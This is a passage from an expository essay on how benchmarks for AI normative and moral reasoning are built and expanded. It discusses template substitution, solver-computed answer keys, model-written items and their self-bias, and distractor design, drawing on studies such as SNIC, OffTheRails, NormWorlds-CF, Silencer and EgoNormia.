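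SNIC's list of norms has exceptions of this sort. Norm 2 requires people who are cleaning to clean what is dirty, but Norm 5 makes an exception for things that someone is using, and Norm 6 puts hazards first. Suppose the answer in a cleaning scene is a dirty mug. If a guest is drinking from it, the mug is no longer the answer under Norm 5. If there is a broken plate on the floor, the plate is more urgent under Norm 6. The builders foresaw these exceptions, so they could keep them out of the ordinary cleaning scenes, but they couldn't do the same for exceptions they hadn't thought of.

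A few invented substitutions show how easily this can happen. About one in seven SNIC scenes takes place in a garden, so suppose the cleaning template replaces the mugs with garden trowels, one clean and one dirty. Jordan is cleaning and asks for the trowel, and the template's answer is the dirty one. But if the cleaning consists of clearing weeds out of a flower bed, either trowel will do for digging. The generator has kept the word "dirty", but dirt is expected on a trowel, so it isn't a reason to wash it as it would be on a mug.

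Substituting a towel changes only the kind of object, but the result is worse. A towel is a natural candidate for the slot because the spatula scene already includes one. But someone who is cleaning and asks for "the towel" probably wants a clean one to wipe things with. The template would still mark the dirty towel as correct, because it treats every object as something to be cleaned, and people also use towels to clean.

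An implausible setting can also change which answers seem reasonable. If Jordan is serving drinks in a library, the clean mug still seems the best answer. But many libraries don't allow drinks, so a reader may decide that Jordan must be clearing up, which makes the dirty mugs reasonable. SNIC seems to avoid this case by using the library only in its own category. Serving drinks in a garden is ordinary, and cooking in a banquet hall is odd but doesn't obviously change which mug the cook wants.

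Substitutions are most likely to break items about conflicts between norms. *Robots That Perform Norm-Based Reference Resolution* cites work by Malle and colleagues which found that norms depend on context and differ in how strongly they bind. A substitution can therefore change which of two norms takes priority, even when both still apply. For example, broken glass on the floor clearly needs attention before a dirty mug, but a cracked plastic cup substituted for the glass may not.

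Most of SNIC's answer keys are probably right, since most kitchen objects behave much like mugs and spatulas. But the argument that they are correct by construction gives no estimate of how many are wrong. The errors would also come in batches, because if the rules don't fit towels, the key would be wrong in every cleaning scene where someone asks for one.

### Changing the answer on purpose

A builder can also edit a fact that the norm depends on, so that the answer should change in a predicted way. In Jordan's scene, replacing "cooking" with "cleaning" should change the answer from the clean mug to the dirty ones. This edit exposes a model that always picks the clean mug, but the builder must know the new answer, which requires at least as much normative knowledge as making an answer-preserving change.

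To build NormBank, their collection of situational norms, Ziems and colleagues got this knowledge from people. They gave annotators a behaviour and a setting, and asked for circumstances in which the behaviour would be expected, okay or unexpected. For example, drinking coffee is normal for a customer in a café, but not for a barista working there or a child in a classroom. Builders of earlier collections usually gave annotators a situation and asked what people should do in it.

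The annotators built these circumstances by using "and" and "or" to join conditions about the place, the person's role and attributes, and what else was happening. For example, spitting at a dentist's office is unexpected if the person is the dentist, or if the person is a patient and is checking in. The average norm has 2.6 conditions. Each annotator saw the full circumstances when choosing a label, so no label depends on an assumption about which details matter.

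That didn't make the labels reliable. The outside judges who found only 55% of the situations fully correct also found that about one in six had conditions that couldn't all be true together. NormBank's labels also mix two kinds of expectation. "Unexpected" covers both what is forbidden and what is merely very improbable. Wearing a dinner jacket to the supermarket is improbable, but it breaks no significant rule. When a label changes from "okay" to "unexpected", the change may be in what people usually do rather than in what they are allowed to do.

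Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, built the contrasts into a template and then asked people about a sample of the results. In each story of their benchmark, OffTheRails, someone's action or inaction leads to both a good outcome and a harm. The template is based on a causal graph, a diagram of what brings about what, and varies it in three ways:

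- The harm is either a means to the good outcome or a side effect of it.
- The harm is either avoidable or would have happened anyway.
- The person either acts or fails to prevent someone else from acting.

Every scenario has all eight combinations, so 50 scenarios give 400 items. GPT-4 wrote the pieces of each story and a program joined them.

In one scenario, an architect called Noor can renovate a city park, which will improve its facilities but temporarily deprive residents of a place they love. In the avoidable version, the park stays open if Noor does nothing, while in the unavoidable version a city construction mandate would close it anyway. The template turns Noor's act into an omission by having a colleague do the renovation, which Noor could stop but doesn't.

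To check that the harms and benefits were about as large as intended, Fränken and colleagues first asked 80 people to rate outcomes from ten scenarios on a seven-point scale. People rated the severe harms 1.42 points worse than the mild ones and the very good outcomes 0.69 points better than the mildly good ones, so they did notice the intended differences.

Then 100 other people read stories from the ten scenarios, using only the mild versions. There were 80 items with about 20 ratings each. Participants rated whether the person's conduct was permissible and whether the person intended the harm. The table gives the estimated differences, with 95% credible intervals in brackets. (Given the statistical model and the data, the true difference has a 95% probability of lying in that range.)

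| Comparison | Difference in permissibility | Difference in intention |
|---|---|---|
| Means minus side effect | −0.09 (−0.16 to −0.03) | 0.19 (0.11 to 0.27) |
| Avoidable minus unavoidable | −0.24 (−0.31 to −0.18) | 0.33 (0.25 to 0.41) |
| Act minus omission | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.15) | 0.03 (−0.06 to 0.11) |

Based on earlier research, Fränken and colleagues predicted negative numbers throughout the first column and positive numbers throughout the second. They expected people to judge harm less permissible and more intentional when it was a means, when it was avoidable, and when it was caused by acting. The predictions about means and avoidable harm held, though the effects were small. The prediction about acting failed. The paper's text reports no credible difference between acts and omissions, but the permissibility interval excludes zero in the opposite direction from the prediction. Participants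 judged acts slightly *more* permissible than omissions.

The template's label was technically accurate, since Noor does fail to prevent the renovation. But creating the omission required adding a colleague, so the template changed two things at once. Fränken and colleagues suggest that people may judge failing to stop another person differently from letting nature take its course, as when someone doesn't divert a runaway trolley. Readers may also have thought that it isn't Noor's place to interfere in a colleague's project, or that a temporarily closed park is too trivial for the distinction to matter. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

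OffTheRails has no answer key of this kind. If its answers had been set by a rule that the omission is always more permissible than the act, the key would have contradicted the human participants' judgments on average. It would also have penalised the two models in the study, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, for agreeing with people, because neither model's ratings showed a clear difference in permissibility between acts and omissions.

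Even the successful predictions wouldn't justify an answer key for each item. With an average difference of −0.09 across ten scenarios, there could be several where people didn't distinguish a means from a side effect, or where the difference went the other way. The remaining 320 items have no human ratings.

### Keys from a solver

In the kitchen scenes, nobody can list every norm that might bear on the answer. Zhang (2026), in *NormWorlds-CF*, published in July, avoids this problem by inventing small worlds in which the list is complete. Each world is written as

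*w* = (*F*, *R*, *P*, *q*)

where *F* is a set of facts, *R* a set of rules, *P* a set of priorities between rules, and *q* the question. A solver, with no language model involved, takes *w* and returns the answer.

In Zhang's small example, the question is whether Alice may enter an archive. The facts are that she is an apprentice and is on an emergency rescue. Rule 1 forbids apprentices to enter, rule 2 permits entry during an emergency rescue, and rule 2 has priority over rule 1. The solver finds the rules whose conditions hold (here, both), detects the conflict between the prohibition and the permission, and uses the priority to conclude that Alice may enter.

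The benchmark contains 270 families of worlds. Each family has one original world and four variants, one for each kind of edit in the table, for a total of 1,080 pairs of an original and a variant across the benchmark. The table's last column applies the edits to Alice's case.

| Kind of edit | What changes | May Alice enter? |
|---|---|---|
| Surface | The order of the facts, rules or priorities | Yes |
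| Distractor | Irrelevant facts or rules are added | Yes |
| Support | The emergency is removed | No |
| Priority | The priority of rule 2 is removed | The conflict is unresolved |

In these worlds, a fact is "non-essential" in an exact sense if no rule has a condition about it. Suppose we add the fact that Alice has red hair, and no rule has a condition about hair. The same rules apply as before, so the same conflicts arise, the same priorities settle them, and the answer is the same. We can check the second premise of the argument from construction by searching the rules for "hair", and the third premise is a small theorem. The solver then confirms the result by solving the world with and without the added fact.

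The solver also handles defeasible norms, such as the ban on apprentices, to which the rescue rule is an exception. Adding the emergency to a world without one changes the answer from no to yes. But the solver applies only the exceptions the builder wrote down.

The solver also returns what Zhang calls a certificate, which identifies the rule that decided the case, the rules it defeated and the facts it relied on. This is useful because there are so few possible answers that a model can often be right without following the rules. Zhang trained a small model on correct answers alone, and it answered every question of that kind correctly. When the task was to reject a wrong answer and give the exact reason, the model scored zero, although it filled in some parts of the reason correctly.

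Another of Zhang's experiments shows why a set needs both answer-preserving and answer-changing edits. Zhang trained Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, to compare the two worlds in a pair and describe what had changed. When the reward was mainly for getting the entire description right, the model correctly reported the change in the answer for 61% of pairs and distinguished edits that mattered from edits that didn't for 79%. When the reward was for the answers alone, the first figure rose to 74%, but the second fell to 70% because the model had become too ready to report a change. A test with only answer-changing edits would have shown the improvement and missed the decline.

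A solver guarantees that the answer follows from the rules it was given, but not that anyone holds those rules. If the builder had reversed the priority, so that the ban on apprentices overrode the emergency, the solver would have returned "forbidden" with an equally valid certificate, and most people would presumably object. Zhang presents the benchmark as a laboratory and says that it can't replace legal expertise.

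The solver also does not check the English. It works on symbols, and a template turns the same symbols into the text the model reads. If a sentence does not make clear which rule has priority, the answer key may be wrong for the text even though it is correct for the symbols. The first safeguard is to have someone read the templates.

DeonticBench, by Dou and colleagues, starts with known answers to questions about existing rules and adds programs that reproduce them, whereas Zhang starts with rules and computes the answers. Of its 6,232 tasks, 5,314 cover state housing law, 376 federal tax, 300 airline baggage and 242 immigration appeals. The rules have authority outside the benchmark because legislatures, agencies and airlines adopted them. It is still uncertain whether each program correctly represents the rule.

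When the answer is a tax bill, a match between the program's output and the known answer is strong evidence that the program is right, since a wrong program is unlikely to produce the exact dollar amount. A match is much weaker evidence in housing law, where every answer is yes or no. If the language model's programs ran but answered at random, at least one of its two attempts would match 75% of the time. Dou and colleagues reduced this risk by having experts review a random sample of the early programs. The experts checked that the code covered all the legally relevant conditions and stated the facts without giving away the answer, and programs that failed went back for another try.

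The matching test may also have made the benchmark less representative. The source dataset for housing law had 6,853 questions, about 1,500 more than DeonticBench kept. If it dropped most of the others because no program matched the label, the benchmark favours statutes that are easy to turn into code. Vague provisions, such as those about what is "reasonable", are probably the hardest to encode, and a normative benchmark would be most informative on them.

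SNIC's norms about objects such as mugs aren't law, so a solver can't give its answers the authority that DeonticBench gets from the law. A solver could still find the scenes that most need human judgment. The builders could write their nine categories as rules, add only the priorities that people had clearly endorsed, and run the solver on all 9,000 scenes. If it returned a single object, they would know that their own rules agreed on the answer. If it returned an unresolved conflict, or a different object from the one in the template's key, they would know to show that scene to people first. This check would still miss the problem with the towel unless someone had written a rule about towels.

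## Expanding the set with language models

A language model can write a sensible scene about a towel without being given a rule about towels, because its training text contains many descriptions of people cleaning. It can also write about hospitals, contracts and quarrels between neighbours, for which nobody has a list of slots. But the builder has to read the items to find out what changed from one to the next, which they would already know if a program had applied written rules. The more of each item the model writes, the more the builder has to check.

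### Slots, scenarios and arguments

The builder keeps the most control when the model only fills slots in a fixed template. Mills, Su and colleagues (2023), in *ALMANACS*, went a little further and had GPT-4 write the templates as well as the phrases that go into them. Each template has five slots with 15 phrases each, which gives 759,375 possible questions. As with SNIC's slots, the faults lie in the combinations. In one published sample, sending electricity to a children's hospital would protect a historic archive. In another, an accident brings two patients to a small hospital, and these two consist of a famous pianist and a *group* of convicted criminals. Nothing in the procedure checks whether the phrases fit together. (OffTheRails reduced this risk by having GPT-4 write the pieces for each story separately.)

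ALMANACS tests whether explanations of a model's behaviour help to predict its answers, so it has no answer key that these clashes could make wrong. From 6,812 templates, Mills and colleagues kept the 15 on each topic for which a simple statistical method had most trouble predicting the answers of the model under study. This filter may have favoured the clashes, because an incoherent question could easily draw erratic answers.

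The builder gives up more control by asking for whole scenarios. *Right vs. Right* (2024) contains 1,730 dilemmas that two models wrote from a domain and a pair of conflicting values, so the builder at least knows which values each story was supposed to contain. For *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025), Geng, Chen and colleagues extracted 39 moral principles from Michael Sandel's book *Justice* and had three models write 600 dilemmas from them. They told the models to include several stakeholders and constraints, to leave no obviously correct answer, and not to explain which principles were in conflict unless clarity required it.

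In one of the resulting dilemmas, street artists want to perform in a public square. They have a permit to assemble but, because of a backlog, none for amplified sound or projections. Earlier events have kept neighbours awake, shopkeepers fear losing weekend trade, and a busy bus lane runs nearby. The dilemma suited Geng and colleagues, who were studying whether conversation shifts a model's opinions and wanted cases on which models disagreed. It would make a poor seed for controlled expansion, because it is unclear which norm should decide the case or which fact would have to change to alter the answer. The story also gives the officials three options, but the yes-or-no question that follows omits the compromise, a scaled-down show.

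A model can instead extract items from a text that people wrote, so the builder can check each item against that text. The model still selects which parts become items and words them.

### Reconstructing moral arguments

Kierans and colleagues used extraction for their July 2026 benchmark, which tests argument reconstruction. *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (2026) defines this task as extracting an argument's stated and unstated premises and arranging them so that they imply the conclusion.

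One model, Qwen3.7-Max, generated all the arguments from three articles in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, on consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics. Expert review then removed about a third of them. Some paraphrased the article unfaithfully, some had premises that didn't justify the conclusion, and some had conclusions that were trivial given the premises. One argument that survived runs roughly as follows:

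1. False belief is bad in itself, whether or not it hurts anyone.
2. Deceiving people and breaking promises cause false beliefs, or are attempts to cause them.
3. Acts that bring about something bad in itself are wrong unless something overrides this.
4. Therefore, deceiving people and breaking promises are wrong even when they cause no pain or loss of pleasure.

Each argument yields up to two questions. In conclusion recovery, the model receives the source passage and the premises and must supply the conclusion. In premise recovery, it receives the passage and the conclusion and must supply the premises. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judges which answers match the key.

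The score is F1, which combines two measures. Suppose the model lists *g* claims, the key contains *k*, and *m* of them match. Precision is the share of the model's claims that are right, and recall is the share of the key that the model found:

precision = *m*/*g*

recall = *m*/*k*

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2*m*/(*g* + *k*)

F1 is 1 when the model lists everything in the key and nothing else. Adding extra items lowers precision and leaving out items in the key lowers recall, so either one lowers F1.

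Twelve models scored between 0.39 and 0.51, averaged over three runs. All of them recovered premises better than conclusions, by about 0.08 on average. Giving them the theory's name, definitions of its concepts or the entire article made little difference.

### When the format looks like difficulty

Scores around 0.5 may reflect how many conclusions the models listed rather than how hard the task is. Each conclusion question has only one correct answer, but the original prompt told models to include every conclusion the premises support. Kierans and colleagues found that models often listed three to six. If a model lists three conclusions and one is right, its F1 is 2 × 1/(3 + 1), or 0.5. If it lists six, its F1 is 0.29. A model that listed this many could find the right conclusion every time and still score no better than the models in the test.

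Models also lost points by splitting one conclusion into several. The conclusion above covers both deception and promise-breaking. A model that listed these separately could score zero, because the judge compared each answer with the whole conclusion and marked neither as a match.

In a follow-up with newer models, Kierans and colleagues told each model how many premises the key contained. The table gives the F1 scores they report for four of the models.

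| Model | Asked for all premises | Told the number of premises | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.488 | 0.665 | 0.177 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.519 | 0.679 | 0.160 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.510 | 0.662 | 0.152 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.461 | 0.604 | 0.143 |

Both conditions used the same arguments. A builder who saw only the lower scores might have concluded that models can't reconstruct moral arguments, when much of the shortfall arose because the number of claims to list wasn't specified.

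The number of premises is arguably a hint as well as a formatting instruction, because deciding which premises an argument needs is part of reconstructing it, and a model that knows there are three has less to decide. But the number also reflects how Qwen3.7-Max happened to divide the argument, since "deception and promise-breaking are wrong" can be counted as one claim or two. Kierans and colleagues avoided this problem in another experiment by adding a short explanation of what counts as an argument, which revealed nothing about any particular key. When the prompt also named the theory, the explanation raised the scores of GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro by 0.07 to 0.11 and left Gemini 3.1 Pro's about the same. So at least some of the apparent difficulty came from the instructions.

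Format doesn't fully explain GPT-5.1's lead. When all five models received the same improved instructions, the average score rose from 0.51 to 0.58, but GPT-5.1 still led the others by about 0.09, almost entirely because of the conclusion questions. That lead is hard to interpret because the judge agreed only moderately with a human grader (a kappa of about 0.52), and Kierans and colleagues had chosen the judge by checking its grades on answers from two other models. They also had no human scores for comparison, so nobody knows what a good F1 on this benchmark is.

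Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores on conclusion questions rose by between 0.13 and 0.27 when the source passage was removed. Kierans and colleagues infer that models learned these famous arguments in training and that the passage leads them to list extra claims. That is probably part of the explanation, but some conclusions are also easy to work out from the premises alone. In the published example from deontology, the premises state that people have a right not to be used as a mere means without their consent, and that this right covers their bodies, labour and talents. The conclusion is that one must never use people in this way.

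### One interpretation in every key

The argument about deception is only one interpretation of its source. The encyclopedia's author explains how consequentialists who value knowledge *can* account for the wrongness of lying and promise-breaking, and adds that there is more to say. A model might therefore answer, "Consequentialists can explain why lying is wrong even when it hurts nobody." This answer is arguably closer to the passage than the key is, but Kierans and colleagues list such shifts to a more general claim among the reasons models lost points. The key also drops a qualification. Its third premise allows for something to override the wrong, but its conclusion has no exceptions, so it doesn't strictly follow.

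A human author could have made the same choices, but one model, Qwen3.7-Max, made them for every argument in the benchmark. If it tends to turn explanations into assertions, it probably did so throughout. Kierans and colleagues call this a monoculture risk, and point out that the human review concentrated on removing bad arguments rather than adding new perspectives. Such a review improves the set's precision but not its recall, because removing bad arguments doesn't recover objections that the model overlooked in an article.

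Some evidence suggests that models draw on a narrower range of moral considerations than people do. Russo and colleagues compared how models and people explained their judgments of dilemmas from Reddit. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6% of all the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2% for people's ten most common. These models were judging dilemmas rather than writing them, but a model that explains its judgments mostly with ten values may well build its dilemmas around the same ten.

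### Do models do better on their own items?

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Silencer*, tested whether models have an advantage on benchmarks they wrote themselves. Because benchmarks differ in difficulty, they divided each model's score on its own benchmark by the average score of a group of reference models. Self-bias is this ratio minus the same ratio on a human-written benchmark. A model that scores average on the human benchmark and 10% above average on its own has a self-bias of 0.10.

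Across seven models, the average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. Yuan and colleagues then looked for the cause by changing one part of the benchmark at a time:

| What the model supplied | Self-bias, mathematics | Self-bias, language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Wording only (it paraphrased human questions) | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Choice of questions only | 0.025 | 0.008 |
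| Answer key only (for human questions) | 0.092 | 0.055 |

Most of the advantage came from wrong answer keys. If a model wrongly predicts that someone who is cleaning wants the clean mug, it will mark the clean mug as the correct answer and later get a point for choosing it. The estimate of how much the choice of questions contributed is the least certain of the three, because Yuan and colleagues used another model, o3-mini, in place of human annotators.

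None of these items were moral or social. The same mechanism should apply to moral and social items, but it would probably be harder to notice there, since a wrong sum is easier to spot than a slightly odd judgment about what a colleague owes you. Models from the same family may share the advantage if they make the same mistakes, but these averages cover only models answering items they wrote themselves.

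*When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) found a stronger effect in translation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote texts in less widely used languages such as Bemba and Aymara, then scored all three models' translations of them into English. On average, each model scored its own translations highest. The bias was smaller when an independent program scored the translations, so writing the texts and scoring the translations both contributed to it.

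The results are more reassuring for benchmarks in English. The bias mostly disappeared when the models wrote English texts for translation. Xu and colleagues also tested general chatbot requests and describe the bias in English as near zero. That fits Gemini and Claude, but GPT-4.1 ranked itself 0.205 places higher than its rivals ranked it, hardly different from 0.218 places in Bemba. Some of this gap wasn't favouritism, since GPT-4.1's benchmark also gave the other two models better ranks than they got elsewhere.

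Items written by a model may also be easier for models in general. For *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had models write new versions of two reading tests, one about negation and one about quantities. The new items often met the original guidelines and cost far less than the human-written ones, but they were less challenging for models. However, *How to Get Your LLM to Generate Challenging Problems for Evaluation* (2025) describes a procedure designed to produce problems that are hard even for the model that wrote them, and the resulting problems challenged all 15 models tested.

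### The same story again

In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026), Thennal D K and Hatzel compared stories by ten models with stories people posted on a Reddit writing forum. The models' stories were consistently more alike than the people's. Telling a model what to avoid didn't fix this, and neither did changing its temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are.

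They also found that a typical story from a leading model resembles individual human stories well enough. The lack of variety is visible only across the whole collection, so a reviewer who approves generated scenarios one at a time could accept every one and still end up with a repetitive benchmark.

Moral writing shows signs of the same thing. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) presents 14 morals that each model drew from one story alongside a sample of human ones, and the models' morals repeat the same words and sentence structures. This example covers only one story, so it doesn't show how common the repetition is. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) collected five responses from each of six models to moral scenarios, but used only the first because the five were so similar. Running one generator several times may therefore add little variety.

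Repetition matters most in a normative benchmark when items test the same norm. Suppose one generated dilemma is about a nurse who hides a mistake from a patient, and another is about a mechanic who hides one from a customer. They share few words, but a model that handles one will probably handle the other. A thousand such dilemmas would test honesty about mistakes thoroughly but might not test other norms, such as gratitude, at all.

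### What the remedies achieve

The remedy with the best evidence is to use several generators. Geng and colleagues mixed three models to avoid bias, and *Right vs. Right* uses equal numbers of items from two models. Yuan and colleagues tested the idea directly. In mathematics, they first had the models share topics, paraphrase one another's questions and reconsider their answer keys in light of the others' answers. This reduced self-bias only from 0.121 to 0.100. Pooling the items then reduced it to 0.022, and giving more weight to the more reliable generators reduced it to 0.014. The correlation with scores on the human benchmark rose from 0.79 to 0.94.

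Much of the gain from pooling comes from dilution. If three models contribute equally, each wrote a third of the items it answers, so a self-bias of 0.100 should fall to about 0.033, close to the 0.031 that Yuan and colleagues measured. Wrong keys remain, but they favour one model less heavily. The share of keys that o3-mini marked as correct rose only from 87.7% to 89.2%. The pooled benchmark is therefore much better for ranking models than for measuring how often they are right. Pooling also can't remove habits that all the generators share, and the similarity of stories across models suggests that such habits exist.

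Having people write the answer keys addresses the largest source of self-bias that Yuan and colleagues found. STAR already does this, with a model writing the scenarios and ten people judging each one. Nobody seems to have measured how much self-bias this removes on moral items, but the mathematics results suggest it would remove most of it. However, paying people to write the keys is an expense that builders hoped to avoid by using a model.

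Removing near-duplicates also helps. Xu and colleagues took 200 texts from each model and compared the 50 that most resembled the model's other texts with the 50 that resembled them least. When an independent program did the scoring, self-bias was smaller on the least similar texts for all three models, falling from −0.240 to −0.170 for Gemini, for example. This requires generating about four times as many texts as the benchmark needs. But their filter compares strings of characters, so it would keep both the nurse and the mechanic items. To catch such repetition, a builder would have to label each item with its norm and the facts that decide it, and compare the labels.

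Reviewers can also add what the generator missed. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes projects in which people expand generated questions or make them harder, though it gives no measure of how much this helps. To find gaps, a builder can compare model-written and human-written material on the same cases. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) compares scoring criteria for moral dilemmas in this way, looking for points that only the humans or only the model included.

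Kierans and colleagues propose running their generator several times with several models, or having experts write the arguments from scratch, but they haven't tested either. A smaller first step would be to ask a philosopher to list the arguments in one of the three articles before seeing the generated ones. If the philosopher found 20 and the benchmark had 12 of them, the builders would know roughly how much their generator had missed and would have eight new arguments to add.

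## Wrong answers that compete with the right one

Most generated items come with options, so anyone who expands a benchmark has to supply wrong answers, which test writers call distractors, as well as situations. SNIC's generator supplies them by placing other objects beside the one the speaker wants. Changing the distractors can make an item much easier or harder without changing the norm.

### Tempting but wrong

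A good distractor must be wrong, and it must attract someone who lacks the ability being tested. *Beyond Fine-Tuning* (Alhazmi, Sheng and Zhang, 2026) illustrates the second condition with a question that asks what H₂O is the formula for. An earlier automatic method offered carbon, nitrogen and helium as wrong answers. Hydrogen and oxygen are better, because a student who recognises the letters but doesn't know the compound may well choose one of them.

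The two conditions conflict, because the more an option resembles the right answer, the more likely it is to be right as well. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the widely used knowledge test MMLU, added distractors written by language models. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran et al., 2026) compared the two tests and found that average accuracy across ten models fell from 79% on MMLU to 63% on MMLU-Pro. But the share of questions with an implausible distractor rose from 7% to 17%, and the share with more than one correct answer rose from 10% to 22%. In one question about how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles, the keyed answer is "zero" and one of the new distractors is "does not change".

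These percentages are rough, since they come from language models that agreed only moderately with human annotators. MMLU-Pro also has more options per question, so each question is more likely to contain a bad one. Even so, some of the fall in accuracy evidently came from models choosing a second right answer.

Asking people to rate distractors doesn't necessarily reveal which ones are also correct. In a study by Alhazmi and colleagues, six academics and doctors rated distractors for 30 questions on a five-point scale. Distractors written by GPT-3.5 scored higher than the original ones on relevance (4.14 against 3.73) and on the ability to mislead (3.51 against 3.28). The raters didn't separately score whether an option was wrong, so a second correct answer could have scored well on both.

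Making sure that a distractor is wrong is harder still for norms, because several actions may be acceptable and the test-taker has to pick the best one. Suppose a colleague is carrying a heavy box, and you could take one end, hold the door or ask whether they want help. If the key is "take one end", the other two are wrong only because people supposedly rank them lower. Someone may choose "hold the door" because they don't know that people should help each other, or because they think it rude to grab a person's box without asking, and both count as the same error.

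### Right actions for the wrong situation

*EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) presents a clever way to write tempting distractors for questions about norms. The benchmark has 1,853 items based on first-person video clips, and the model must choose what the person wearing the camera should do next. In one clip, a hiking partner is stuck in mud, so the norm of helping conflicts with the norm of keeping a safe distance. The best action is to go to the dry ground first. *NoRA* (2026), a newer benchmark, describes EgoNormia as its closest predecessor.

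The options come from a procedure with five steps:

1. A model describes the clip, including the people, their roles, the place and the activity.
2. A language model writes the best action for that situation.
3. It then alters the situation in three ways so that different norms apply, for example by changing someone's role or the weather.
4. It writes the best action for each altered situation, and these three actions become the distractors.
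5. The builders add "None" as a fifth option.

The table shows the example that Rezaei and colleagues gave the model to imitate.

| Situation | Best action in that situation | Use in the item |
|---|---|---|
| An owner walks a dog beside a road on a sunny day | Guide the dog along the sidewalk on a leash | Answer key |
| A dog trainer meets a stray | Call the dog with a treat and lead it to a shelter | Distractor |
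| Someone with a tiny dog reaches a muddy field | Carry the dog across the field | Distractor |
| A blind person walks a guide dog through a crowded city | Let the dog guide you by its harness | Distractor |

Every option is the right thing to do in some situation, so a model has to work out which situation it is in to choose correctly. It can't rule out the distractors for being rude or dangerous, as it could if the builder had asked for three bad ways to treat a dog.

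The example also has weaknesses. A model can rule out the muddy field if it sees a dry road, and the harness if the dog isn't wearing one, without knowing any norm about dogs. Rezaei and colleagues told the generator not to reveal the situation in the wording of an action, but the actions in their own example do reveal it. They also told the models under test not to eliminate an option only because it mentions something missing from the scene, which is a strange instruction when the model can see that there is no mud.

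A distractor can also be acceptable in the original situation. Carrying a tiny dog beside a busy road is reasonable whether or not there is mud. The generator had instructions to write actions that would be out of place in the original scene, but until people reviewed the items, only the model had judged whether they were.

I would expect a further shortcut from the way the procedure starts with ordinary life and then departs from it.

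Owners usually walk their dogs on a leash, while strays, muddy fields and guide dogs are less common. So a model could often find the correct answer by choosing the most ordinary action, without watching the clip.

### With and without the video

To catch such items, Rezaei and colleagues used blind filtering, which removes items whose answer is obvious without the video. They then measured a blind baseline, the score models reach from the options alone. The table gives results for the four models they tested both with and without the video. "Best action" counts an item as correct only if the model chose both the best action and the best justification for it. "Sensible actions" is a separate task that allows several answers.

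| Model | Best action, no video | Best action, video | Sensible actions, no video | Sensible actions, video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.7% | 39.8% | 55.9% | 59.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 12.2% | 41.7% | 46.6% | 54.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21.2% | 45.3% | 54.0% | 61.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22.1% | 53.7% | 41.4% | 56.7% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest score with video, 31.6 points above its score without video. This is good evidence that the items depend on the scene, but it doesn't establish that they depend on norms, since seeing that there is no mud would also help. To address this, Rezaei and colleagues read the models' reasoning on 100 items and attributed more than 70% of the errors to norms and less than 25% to perception.

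Always choosing the same position in the list scores 25.3%. The score would be 20% if each of the five options were right equally often, and close to 25% if "None" always came in the same place and was almost never right, leaving four real options. The second case seems likely, because the human reviewers could write in a better action when none of the options fitted.

All the blind scores for the best action are below 25.3%, and Rezaei and colleagues conclude that models can't solve the items from cues in the text. But blind filtering can produce low scores even when it removes no cues. Suppose a model guesses blindly on 1,000 items with four real options and gets 250 right by luck. If the builder removes those 250 and the model repeats its guesses on the rest, it will score zero. Rezaei and colleagues removed only items with an obvious answer, so the effect was probably much smaller. Some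 models may also have scored low because they chose "None" or declined to answer without the video.

The comparison with 25.3% is also stricter than it looks, because the correct action and its justification share a position. A model that always picks the same position therefore gets both right whenever it gets one right, whereas a model that guesses them separately among four options would get both right only about 6% of the time. On the action alone, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 28.3% without video, slightly above the score from always picking the same position. A better check would count only the action and use a model that played no part in the filtering.

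The sensible-actions task deals more directly with cases where several actions may be acceptable. The model picks every action it considers sensible, and its score is the number of actions that both the model and the key include, divided by the number that either includes. If the key accepts the leash and carrying the dog, a model that picks only the leash scores 1/2. A model that picks all four actions also scores 1/2, because only two of the four are in the key. Picking too few actions and picking too many therefore both lower the score.

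Video improved GPT-4o's score by only 3.7 points on this task, compared with 22.1 on choosing the best action. Models can apparently judge fairly well whether an action is generally acceptable without knowing the situation, and the blind filter checked only the best action. The models also rank differently on the two tasks. With video, o4-mini chose the best action more often than any other model (60.2%), but it scored 52.8% on sensible actions, below GPT-4o's score without video.

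These scores are out of date. An earlier abstract of *EgoNormia* reported a best score of 45%, and the later version raised it to 54% with newer models. Nobody seems to have published a full-set score for a 2026 model.

### Choosing among three mugs

In the generated SNIC scene from earlier, Jordan is cooking and asks for "the mug". Three of the six objects are mugs, one clean and two dirty. Someone who knows what a mug is but nothing about cleanliness has a one in three chance of picking the right one, compared with one in six for someone choosing at random from all six objects.

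Suppose a scene has *n* objects, *m* of them are the kind the speaker names, and *r* of those *m* are right. Someone who picks any object at random scores *r*/*n* on average, and someone who picks at random among the objects that match the name scores *r*/*m*. Adding an object of another kind, such as a stapler, increases *n* but not *m*, so it makes the item look harder without making it harder for anyone who understands the request.

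The table compares three guessers on Jordan's scene and on a version where Jordan is cleaning and either dirty mug is right.

| Strategy | Cooking | Cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Pick any object | 17% | 33% |
| Pick any mug | 33% | 67% |
| Pick the mug that differs from the other two | 100% | 0% |

The last strategy works in the cooking scene because two mugs are identical and dirty and only one is clean. It doesn't depend on a norm, and the phrase "the mug" gives it some support by suggesting that one mug stands out.

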